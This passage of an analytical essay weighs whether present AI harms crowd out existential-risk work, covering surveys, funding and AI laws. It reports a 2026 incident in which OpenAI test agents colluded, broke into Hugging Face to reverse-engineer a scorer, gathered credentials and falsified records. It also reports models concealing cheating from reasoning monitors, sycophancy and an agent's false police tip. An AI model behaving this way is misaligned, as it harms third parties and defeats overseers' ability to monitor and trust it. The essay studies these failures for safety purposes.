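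Mowshowitz sees harm in the other direction from the same executive order. He thinks the association with AI ethics has made the word "safety" so unwelcome in the administration and among many in Congress that people who want to talk about extinction struggle to get a hearing, although officials often listen once they do. If so, near-term concerns have hurt existential-risk work without taking time or money from it, and surveys of public worry would not show this. But this is one blogger's impression of Washington, and the effect would be hard to separate from the administration's general dislike of regulation.

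### Worry and attention

Researchers have studied this question for longer with climate change than with AI. In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that concern about the environment falls when other worries rise. Studies of the 2008 recession seemed to support her idea. They found that economic trouble displaced concern about the climate, and that some people expressed the change as doubt that the problem was real or severe. COVID-19 then provided a much clearer test, because it became an enormous new worry within weeks.

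Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change didn't shift significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale, a very small effect. After three months of lockdown, 55% chose climate change as the bigger future threat to the world, and 33% chose COVID-19.

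Attention to climate change, however, fell. The same researchers collected almost 124 million tweets sent from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that people in the United States shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content dropped by 80% in the spring of 2020, recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again.

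Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 and attention to it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it didn't. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) analysed nearly 24 million tweets about climate change from 2018 to 2022 and found less fear and anxiety in them when COVID-19 surged, even after allowing for media coverage, hurricanes and the 2020 election. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. This is some evidence against the survey results, but people may write calmer tweets without being less anxious, and those who kept tweeting about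 the climate during a surge may have differed from those who stopped.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. Deepfakes and superintelligence both involve AI, so fear of one may increase fear of the other more easily than fear of a virus increases fear of climate change. But Evensen and colleagues suspect that climate change had become a "permanent member" of people's pool of worry, since beliefs grow more stable as a subject becomes familiar. Most people first heard within the last few years that AI might cause extinction, and their concern may be easier to displace. War might be a closer comparison than the pandemic for the rivalry with China. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites findings that climate worry falls during armed conflicts, although it calls the evidence for the pool-of-worry hypothesis mixed.

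Still, the difference between worry and attention matters for a legislature, which, like a Facebook feed, has room for only so many topics. A committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, whatever its members privately worry about. Voters might stay just as afraid of extinction through a year of deepfake scandals while their representatives hear less and less about it. The pandemic studies therefore give some support to the charge of distraction in politics, although most of them are evidence against it as a claim about how people feel.

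### The record since 2023

Interest in extinction risk jumped in the spring of 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, the pause letter and the extinction statement, creating a rough natural experiment. In late 2023, an AI governance researcher who placed himself nearer to the safety camp than to its critics examined five kinds of evidence and found little sign that interest in present harms had then fallen.

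Besides Biden's order, members of Congress had introduced bipartisan bills that year on subjects including deepfakes, workers' rights, electoral interference and content disclosure. The AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November offers some evidence of crowding out, because three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with matters related to extinction and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That is a plausible reason for an international meeting to specialise, so the summit is weaker evidence than its agenda alone suggests.

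His statistical test used Google searches from January 2022 onwards. He assumed that general interest in AI drives interest in both extinction risk and present harms, and that the other causes of each are independent. On that assumption, when searches for extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero. He said the causal model was wrong, since it probably left out things that affect both kinds of search, and he claimed only weak support from it. The copyright figure is especially hard to interpret because the word covers far more than AI, and searches for it rose over the period anyway.

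He also looked at Twitter followers and funding. Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Narayanan each gained a burst of followers around the time AI extinction risk was in the news, or shortly afterwards. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $1.10 million over two years, after an earlier $1 million over three. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may have been planned before the spring.

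The fifth kind of evidence was a comparison with environmentalism. People who doubt the distraction charge often point out that nobody accuses climate campaigners of distracting from overfishing or the decline of birds. He was unconvinced, because he thought hardly anyone cares about present environmental damage without also caring about climate change, and those few people do make this accusation. Perhaps more people should make it, since air pollution contributes to around a tenth of deaths worldwide.

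Searches for extinction risk, and for the people who warn about it, fell back after the spring, while searches for algorithmic bias and copyright kept rising. Present harms could be crowding out extinction risk, or interest in extinction risk could have faded after a peak in the news, as it does with most subjects. A few months of search data isn't enough to tell which.

Later studies of news coverage describe how attention is divided among AI risks but do not show why. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that coverage became more concerned with danger after the chatbot appeared, and that writers increasingly referred to "AI risks" without specifying which ones. With more coverage of danger overall, one risk could gain coverage without another losing any. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sampled coverage of AI's negative effects and found that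 existential risks featured in 6.7% of it in North America, compared with 50.9% for societal risks and 32.9% for legal and rights-related risks. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share for existential risks, at 9.0%. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the emphasis on different risks varied between countries and, in the United States, with an outlet's political leaning.

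Legislatures show a similar tilt. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by AI committees in US states with a sample of research papers. Misinformation came up in 44% of the reports and 46% of the papers, but the reports gave significantly less space than the papers to severe, unlikely scenarios. At the federal level, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. One was about the future of journalism and another about election deepfakes. The rest had general titles, such as "Principles for Regulation", that were broad enough for witnesses to bring up extinction.

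Extinction gets a small share of both news coverage and state committees' reports, but it might not get more if deepfakes went away. A state committee might leave it out because members find it speculative or think it is the federal government's job. Showing that present harms are to blame would require cases where a legislature was preparing to address catastrophic risk and dropped it when a present harm came up.

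### Money and staff

Spending on catastrophic AI risk has grown very fast. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. Its biosecurity grants, which bear on the danger of AI-designed pathogens, rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million so far in 2026.

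The same funder is also paying for nearer-term work. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million call for proposals on how advances in AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries. Even if all of this money would otherwise have gone to AI safety, the loss would be at most about 3% of what the funder expects to commit to safety this year. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because a global health programme would more likely have funded other global health work.

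Some grants can serve work on both existential risk and present harms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn finances, makes most of its grants to reduce existential risk from AI. The priorities that *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists for Tallinn include off-switches and limits on data centres, but also liability laws and labelling requirements, which a campaigner against deepfakes would want too. Counting a grant for those laws or requirements as money diverted from one cause to the other would be arbitrary.

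Coefficient Giving's growth also suggests that money may no longer be what existential-risk work lacks most. The funder is looking for more ambitious AI safety projects and has started a programme, Project Tailwind, to encourage them. If money is easier to find than people who can use it well, the main concern about displacement is that skilled researchers will move to other subjects.

Staff numbers have grown more slowly than funding. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff worked on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Technical staff doubled from 300 to 600, while non-technical staff grew from 100 to 500, raising the non-technical share from a quarter to almost half. Technical research didn't shrink, and the people who joined governance work may never have been candidates for technical jobs, though someone who thinks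 that technical research is what prevents extinction could still see the change in shares as a drift towards politics.

The totals don't show how many of those 500 people study competition with China, and not all the technical jobs concern extinction. A reply to a reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* explains that the organisations in the technical group work on a range of problems, including the tricks that get chatbots to break their rules, which matter for ordinary misuse as well as for misalignment. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes a newer count for the research programme MATS, which involved several weeks in spring 2026 estimating headcount and spending at every AI safety organisation that could be found. MATS had not yet published the results, which will describe the field just before this year's surge in funding.

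In May 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, guessed that the effective altruist and AI safety communities put ten to a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into an adjacent issue, preventing a small group of people from using AI to seize extreme power. He gave no tally to support this. If he is roughly right, work on power concentration can't have displaced more than about a tenth of the work on safety, even if all of its money and labour would otherwise have gone to safety.

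Priorities may be changing before budgets do, though. MacAskill surveyed people at a meeting on existential security that February and asked them to rank causes as if they were assigning a highly capable person who could do well at any of them. Power concentration came first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. Biorisk came fifth, behind the effect of AI on collective reasoning and the governance of a world that already has AGI. Only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical of attendees. Because the question was about where to assign one more person, a respondent could also think misaligned AI the greater danger and still rank power concentration first because so few people work on it.

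A larger survey found much less agreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three kinds of AI risk worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. The five-year limit would push a long-term concern down the list, so the answers neither confirm nor refute the ranking by MacAskill's 16. But they make it unlikely that AI experts in general have settled on one main concern at the expense of the others.

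Rising totals can also hide displacement inside a single institution. A foundation might double its AI safety budget while its only grant officer who understands methods for controlling advanced systems spends the spring on deepfake proposals. Its published figures would all rise even if a good proposal on control went unread. The same can happen in a ministry where only a few officials know the subject, if each new scandal takes up another month of their year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Stable public concern is compatible with considerable displacement in all four. Detecting it would require other records, such as the proposals a fund turned down or the bills a committee scheduled but never reached.

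## What present failures can teach about catastrophic ones

Work on present AI harms may also inform existential-risk work by showing how a much worse failure would come about. Brauner and Chan, who favour policies that serve both purposes, argue that two problems contribute to many of today's harms and could also lead to extinction. The first is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably behave as intended. The second is that developers who compete with each other and answer to almost no one have strong reasons to skip safety checks.

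To give existential-risk strategists a reason to study present harms, the argument needs three premises:

1. Some present failures have the same causes as catastrophic ones would have.
2. Studying and repairing those failures produces knowledge or institutions that also help against catastrophic ones.
3. Nobody could get that knowledge, or build those institutions, more cheaply in another way.

Brauner and Chan don't discuss the resources it takes to learn from present harms, but a strategist has to consider them. If a small experiment would teach her the same thing, she should run the experiment instead. The premises can also hold for some harms and not others, so there is little point in asking whether present harms in general inform strategy.

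### The Hugging Face incident

The strongest case for shared causes is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software, and the models had fewer safeguards than its public products. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's 37-page report on the incident and a 91-page independent report came out on the same day in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote the independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They drew on six days at OpenAI's offices, more than 70,000 messages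 and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to the test, which early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said they wanted to steal. But the agents believed that an automatic scorer would also check whether they had reached the answers in the intended way, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

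OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns behind the behaviour: cheating to earn a reward, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The company also found that agents had probed the limits of their environment increasingly often during a training run that contributed to the model chiefly responsible, and training then reinforced the habit.

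These causes resemble those that theorists of existential risk have described. Häggström notes that a sufficiently intelligent system should be expected to seek resources, as well as resist shutdown, because resources help with almost any goal. The July agents aimed only to pass a test, yet some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

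The incident also differs greatly from an AI takeover. The agents weren't trying to take control of anything permanently, and OpenAI had given them the task of breaking into software. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, nevertheless gives her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident "feels like" more than half of the way to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Both know the incident well, and they still disagree widely. The incident can show how a loss of control might begin, but a single incident isn't enough to establish a rate for calculating the chance of extinction.

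### A chatbot, a hiring tool and a library of pirated books

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. It withdrew the update within days. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. It acknowledged that the model had reinforced negative emotions and urged people towards impulsive actions. In August the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide. (He died before the April update, so their case concerns the model's design more generally.)

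The cause here is largely the same as in the July incident. OpenAI wanted the model to help users but rewarded it for winning their approval, which is easy to measure. A much more capable system trained this way might learn to win approval by deceiving whoever gives it, though the chatbot did nothing so elaborate. The case also shows how OpenAI weighed its evidence. Some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its ratings looked good.

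Biased hiring software has less in common with catastrophic failures. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had used ten years of mostly male CVs to build an experimental tool for rating job applicants, and that the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Brauner and Chan give a similar example from health care, where a system used past spending to measure need and so underrated the needs of Black patients, on whom hospitals had spent less. In both cases a developer chose a convenient substitute for what it cared about. But the Amazon tool made no plans and couldn't act on the world, so its failure is almost no evidence of whether a capable agent would resist correction.

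The copyright dispute between a group of authors and Anthropic has no technical cause in common with a loss of control. In June 2025 a judge held that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The models had behaved as intended, and people had chosen to keep the pirated books. Competition might have tempted Anthropic to cut corners, and it might also tempt a developer to skip a safety test, but this similarity is too general to teach much about extinction risk because it would apply to nearly any corporate misconduct.

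The damage a failure causes is therefore a poor guide to how much we can learn from it. The agents reached only limited private data at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI, while the copyright case led to one of the largest settlements in the history of AI.

### Whether a cheaper lesson was available

Much of what the July incident taught could have been learned from less serious failures. OpenAI illustrates cheating for reward with a decade-old example, a boat-racing game in which an agent kept collecting the same targets and never finished the race. The Decoder reports that by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It also didn't take a break-in at another company to show that monitors work only when they are turned on. OpenAI had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but didn't run it on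 these tests. It says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

Other findings would have been harder to get. Cotra lists five things she was wrong about when she began: how many agents took part, how much they communicated, what they wanted, how willing they were to fail their own tasks for the sake of the group, and how hard they worked to falsify records of their actions. She has studied AI risk for years, so if these surprised her, few people would have designed an experiment to look for them. Now that the findings are public, researchers can reproduce them under controlled conditions and would learn much less from a second incident of the same kind.

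The information from the incident was also valuable because it changed decisions. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools in training or testing. Finding another biased hiring tool, by contrast, would not change any plan for preventing extinction.

### Reporting, audits and liability

Work on present harms might still produce useful institutions. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions. They want work on today's systems to leave behind "institutions capable of facing whatever future arrives". They say near-term accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other, but that this fails when people treat existential risk as categorically more important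 than present harms. That may be true of cooperation between the two fields, but an institution's usefulness against catastrophic risks doesn't depend on how anyone ranks the risks. An inspectorate set up to combat discrimination can help prevent a catastrophe if it can spot the relevant dangers.

Incident reporting seems to transfer best to catastrophic failures. OpenAI's disclosure in July led its competitor Anthropic to review records of its own tests, where it found failures, most of them minor. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the agents had tried to break into or interfere with federal, state and local government websites. One had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic stopped running some tests, moved others offline and restricted what its models can do on the web.

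Developers largely decide for themselves what to disclose, a weakness that Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* points out. California has sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that the company admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* gives these figures, citing NBC News. If they are right, about two thirds of the incidents were missing from the public record. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told senators that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done. In October the Trump administration ordered AI companies to notify those affected by such incidents and to fix the problems, according to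 The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, which cites Bloomberg.

Outside audits transfer less easily. Brauner and Chan note that auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might one day catch systems that subvert human control. But auditing facial recognition takes little more than the product and a varied set of photographs, and the software makes the same errors whether or not it is being tested. A system with hidden aims might detect the test and behave well until it ends. METR therefore wants investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder.

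Developers still decide whether to grant access on that scale. OpenAI limited the July inquiry to events up to 13 July and could redact anything non-public. Wijk and colleagues accepted computing credits but no payment. They stand by their conclusions, but say their judgment while drafting and editing was influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes.

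Two later reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much the terms of a review can differ. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, a kind of judgment that auditors of hiring software never have to make.

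Nobody can collect damages after an extinction, and even after a lesser catastrophe, a company can't pay more than it is worth. A developer therefore has less to fear from the worst outcomes than their size would suggest. Liability can help against existential risk if courts punish dangerous conduct when it has done little damage. California's suit attempts this by accusing OpenAI of knowingly testing risky models in an unsafe environment, ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about its precautions, all of which would matter just as much if the agents had been more dangerous.

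### Two laws compared

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both kinds of risk in separate clauses. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly about catastrophes. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including one in which a model evades its developer's control.

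| Clause | Duty | Helps with present harms | Helps with catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 5 | Nobody may use AI for harmful manipulation, social scoring and certain other purposes | yes | hardly |
| EU, Article 10 | Makers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, must examine their data for bias | yes | no |
| EU, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data | yes | no |
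| EU, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure | yes | yes |
| California, section 22757.12 | Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and send the state summaries of the risk from models they use internally | no | yes |
| California, section 22757.13 | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | partly | yes |
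| California, Labor Code section 1107.1 | Developers may not punish staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | hardly | yes |

The clauses on testing and reporting help address both present harms and catastrophic risks. A serious incident under the EU act may be a death, a breach of fundamental rights or major damage to property, so the same office could receive reports of a chatbot that contributed to a suicide and an agent that attacked a power grid. California's reporting duty also covers a loss of control that injures a single person. The duties on bias and copyright don't help prevent extinction. The EU has postponed those on bias in hiring until December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

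Neither law clearly covers the Hugging Face incident. Because it injured nobody, it would count under California's act only if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each condition. The EU act mostly exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model chiefly responsible. Both laws cover harm that has already happened better than they cover the near misses on which the transfer argument mostly relies.

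These laws are weaker still on audits and liability. California's act requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any, and the EU act lets developers carry out their own tests. Neither act gives people harmed by a model a right to damages. CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework* reports that California's legislature has also advanced SB 813, a bill on independent verification organisations. People who work on present harms have the opposite complaint about laws like California's. *Testimony* (2026), a statement written for a January hearing on AI risk, objects that New York's recent legislation addresses only large catastrophes and leaves out harms happening now.

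### A failure that allows no second attempt

All of this assumes that developers can correct a failure after they have seen it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that this will stop being true once AI systems are strong enough to overpower humanity. Until then, developers can watch a system fail, work out why and try again. After that, the methods for controlling it have to work the first time, because if they don't, nobody will be left to improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the probe on the ground as often as they like, but they can't reach it after launch, and it may break because of something they couldn't reproduce on Earth.

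The objection matters partly because strong systems might not behave like weak ones, as Häggström explains. A system whose aims conflict with its developers' has reason to hide those aims until it is strong enough to win, so the failures developers see come mostly from systems that hide their aims badly or not at all. The July agents fit this description. They disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, but they did it to fool the automatic scorer and made little effort to deceive people. Cotra thinks they easily could have, and she isn't sure there will be another warning as clear before it is too late.

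But incidents also test whether people will notice warning signs, report them and be willing to stop before the attempt that can't be repeated. OpenAI did badly at noticing and reporting. An agent first left a message for other agents in mid-May, and later that month an internal team noticed such messages and unauthorised internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and testing resumed. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. It seems to have done better at stopping, since it then paused some of its training. It now also expects staff to halt the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

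This reply works better for failures than for successes. A company that overlooks 70,000 messages in a week would almost certainly overlook a quieter group of agents, so a failure is strong evidence that it isn't ready. Catching those messages would have been much weaker evidence that it was ready, because careful agents would be harder to catch. Incidents are therefore most useful to someone who is still deciding whether developers should build systems capable of taking over. They can provide reasons not to build such systems, but no number of well-handled incidents would show that building them is safe. Soares has already decided, so he has little to learn from incidents, though he may benefit from the public's alarm.

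Successful repairs can also create false confidence. Amazon's engineers made their hiring tool ignore the offending words, but Reuters reported that this did not guarantee the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways. OpenAI reports that its monitors are very good at flagging the July activity, but it improved them using what it had learned from that activity. It also found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. This result is reassuring about that test but much less so about others, and OpenAI cautions that future incidents may not resemble this one.

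A fix may even remove the symptom that revealed the problem. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out of its written reasoning and continued to cheat. A developer that trained its agents this way would see fewer alerts and might conclude that they had become safer. METR wants independent investigators to check whether a developer's planned fixes would address the root causes. But OpenAI excluded its own fixes from the July inquiry, so Wijk and colleagues did not assess them.

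## Harms that accumulate and power that concentrates

Existential-risk strategists can learn from a biased hiring tool or a break-in by AI agents even if neither is itself an existential risk. Some researchers go further and argue that certain present harms are already part of existential risk, because they help cause a permanent catastrophe or would become one if they kept growing. If these researchers are right, people who work on those harms are working directly on existential risk, so their work isn't a distraction from it.

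In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, participants' ratings of existential and immediate risks fell into two statistically distinct groups. But this only describes how people classify the risks, and one kind can still lead to the other.

A present harm can be related to an existential catastrophe in at least three ways:

- It can be a risk factor, which makes a catastrophe from some other source more likely. Deepfakes that destroy trust in health authorities won't end civilisation, but they could make an engineered pandemic harder to stop.
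- It can be a step on a path. If automation takes away people's jobs, then their bargaining power and finally their political influence, the last stage depends on the earlier ones.
- It can become a permanent catastrophe once it goes far enough. Toby Ord described to the Los Angeles Review of Books "a world in chains", where a global totalitarian regime holds people in extremely constrained lives. Surveillance in one city is a long way from that, but it is the same kind of thing.

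The remedies differ too. If deepfakes matter only because they worsen pandemics, faster vaccines would remove much of the danger without any action against deepfakes. Someone worried about automation could accept the job losses and protect the political rights of people without work. If a surveillance state is close to becoming permanent, the only remedy may be to stop it from growing.

### How much a risk factor adds

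The term "risk factor" comes from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). The usual example is a war between great powers, which could push them to use or develop weapons of mass destruction. Ord measures a factor's importance by how much existential risk would fall if the factor dropped from its present level to the lowest level it could have:

contribution of f = P(catastrophe | f at its present level) − P(catastrophe | f at its lowest level)

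Ord estimates the total risk this century at one in six, or about 17%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk would be 16% if distrust of government were as low as possible, and 16.999% if no bank used a biased lending model. Distrust then contributes one percentage point and biased lending a thousandth of a point. Both are risk factors, but distrust matters a thousand times as much, so knowing that a harm is a risk factor is of very little use without an estimate of its size.

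The measure is also a limited guide to what to work on. It gives the benefit of removing a factor completely, which no campaign will achieve. A campaign that gets distrust a fiftieth of the way to its minimum might reduce existential risk by 0.02 points, and the marginal test should use that figure. The contributions of different factors also can't simply be added up. If a pandemic would get out of hand only when people distrust their government and the great powers also refuse to cooperate, fixing either problem would prevent the catastrophe, so the measure counts its full risk toward both factors.

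A factor's level can also change. Ord has since written that Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war than anyone expected when he was writing the book.

### Paths from current AI

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, drew a map of how existing AI could raise existential risk without anyone building AGI. These are its main paths:

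| Effect of current AI | What follows | Existential risk it raises |
|---|---|---|
| More rivalry between states | Less care over safety, diverted resources, possibly war | Misaligned AGI, nuclear and biological weapons |
| Polarisation and disinformation on social media | Deadlocked politics, a public that won't act together | Pandemics, climate change |
| Help for people who want to make pathogens | Engineered diseases | Pandemics |
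| Surveillance of citizens | More state power over individuals | A stable repressive regime |
| Richer and more powerful technology companies | Lobbying that weakens political decisions | All of them, slightly |
| Energy used to train models | Carbon emissions | Climate change |

One of these paths is a version of the distraction argument. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think an arms race would draw attention and money away from existential risks, as COVID-19 drew them away from other long-term dangers.

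The map has no numbers, so it can't show which paths matter. The last row comes from an estimate that training a single language model produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. Those emissions do contribute to climate change, but only very slightly. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also chose not to weigh AI's benefits, such as faster detection of cyberattacks, so for some rows it is unclear whether AI raises or lowers the risk overall.

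They tentatively rank relations between states as most important, because these affect five of the six sources of risk on the map, and surveillance as less of a concern, because it leads only to repressive regimes. They call this ranking highly uncertain, and counting the sources each one affects does seem a poor way to rank them. Surveillance has only one arrow on the map, but it leads directly to a permanent catastrophe, while rivalry between states would lead to one only through a war or a careless AGI project, which may never happen.

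### Collapse by accumulation

Adding risk factors doesn't change the ordinary picture of existential catastrophe, in which some decisive disaster comes at the end. Kasirzadeh calls an existential risk *decisive* when an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. In the *accumulative* kind, survivable disruptions add up to an irreversible collapse.

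A superintelligence that takes over is a single source of disruption. It reaches every part of society, and nothing pushes back hard enough to stop it. In the accumulative case many AI systems each disturb a few sectors, and the disturbances meet and reinforce one another. Her illustration, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. (The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.) It runs roughly as follows:

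1. Personalised propaganda and deepfakes make rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to design pathogens.
2. Governments of all kinds watch their citizens, who begin to censor themselves.
3. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies resist the taxes that would pay for a basic income, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
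4. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets that were already unstable collapse, and people riot.
5. Years of disinformation have taught people to blame one another, which gets in the way of restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under conditions that nobody prepared them for.
6. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

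The first five steps are at least imaginable, and several resemble things that have happened on a small scale. The end of the sixth is harder to accept, because civilisations have collapsed before without humanity losing its future. Kasirzadeh considers this objection and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, pointing to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can go global, but the world recovered from it, and the scenario includes no reason why the survivors of a blackout and a series of wars could not rebuild over a few centuries. Unless the wars involve nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, the scenario seems catastrophic but not existential. If they do, the earlier steps look like risk factors in Ord's sense. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker reading of her hypothesis, in which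 the accumulating risk is catastrophic.

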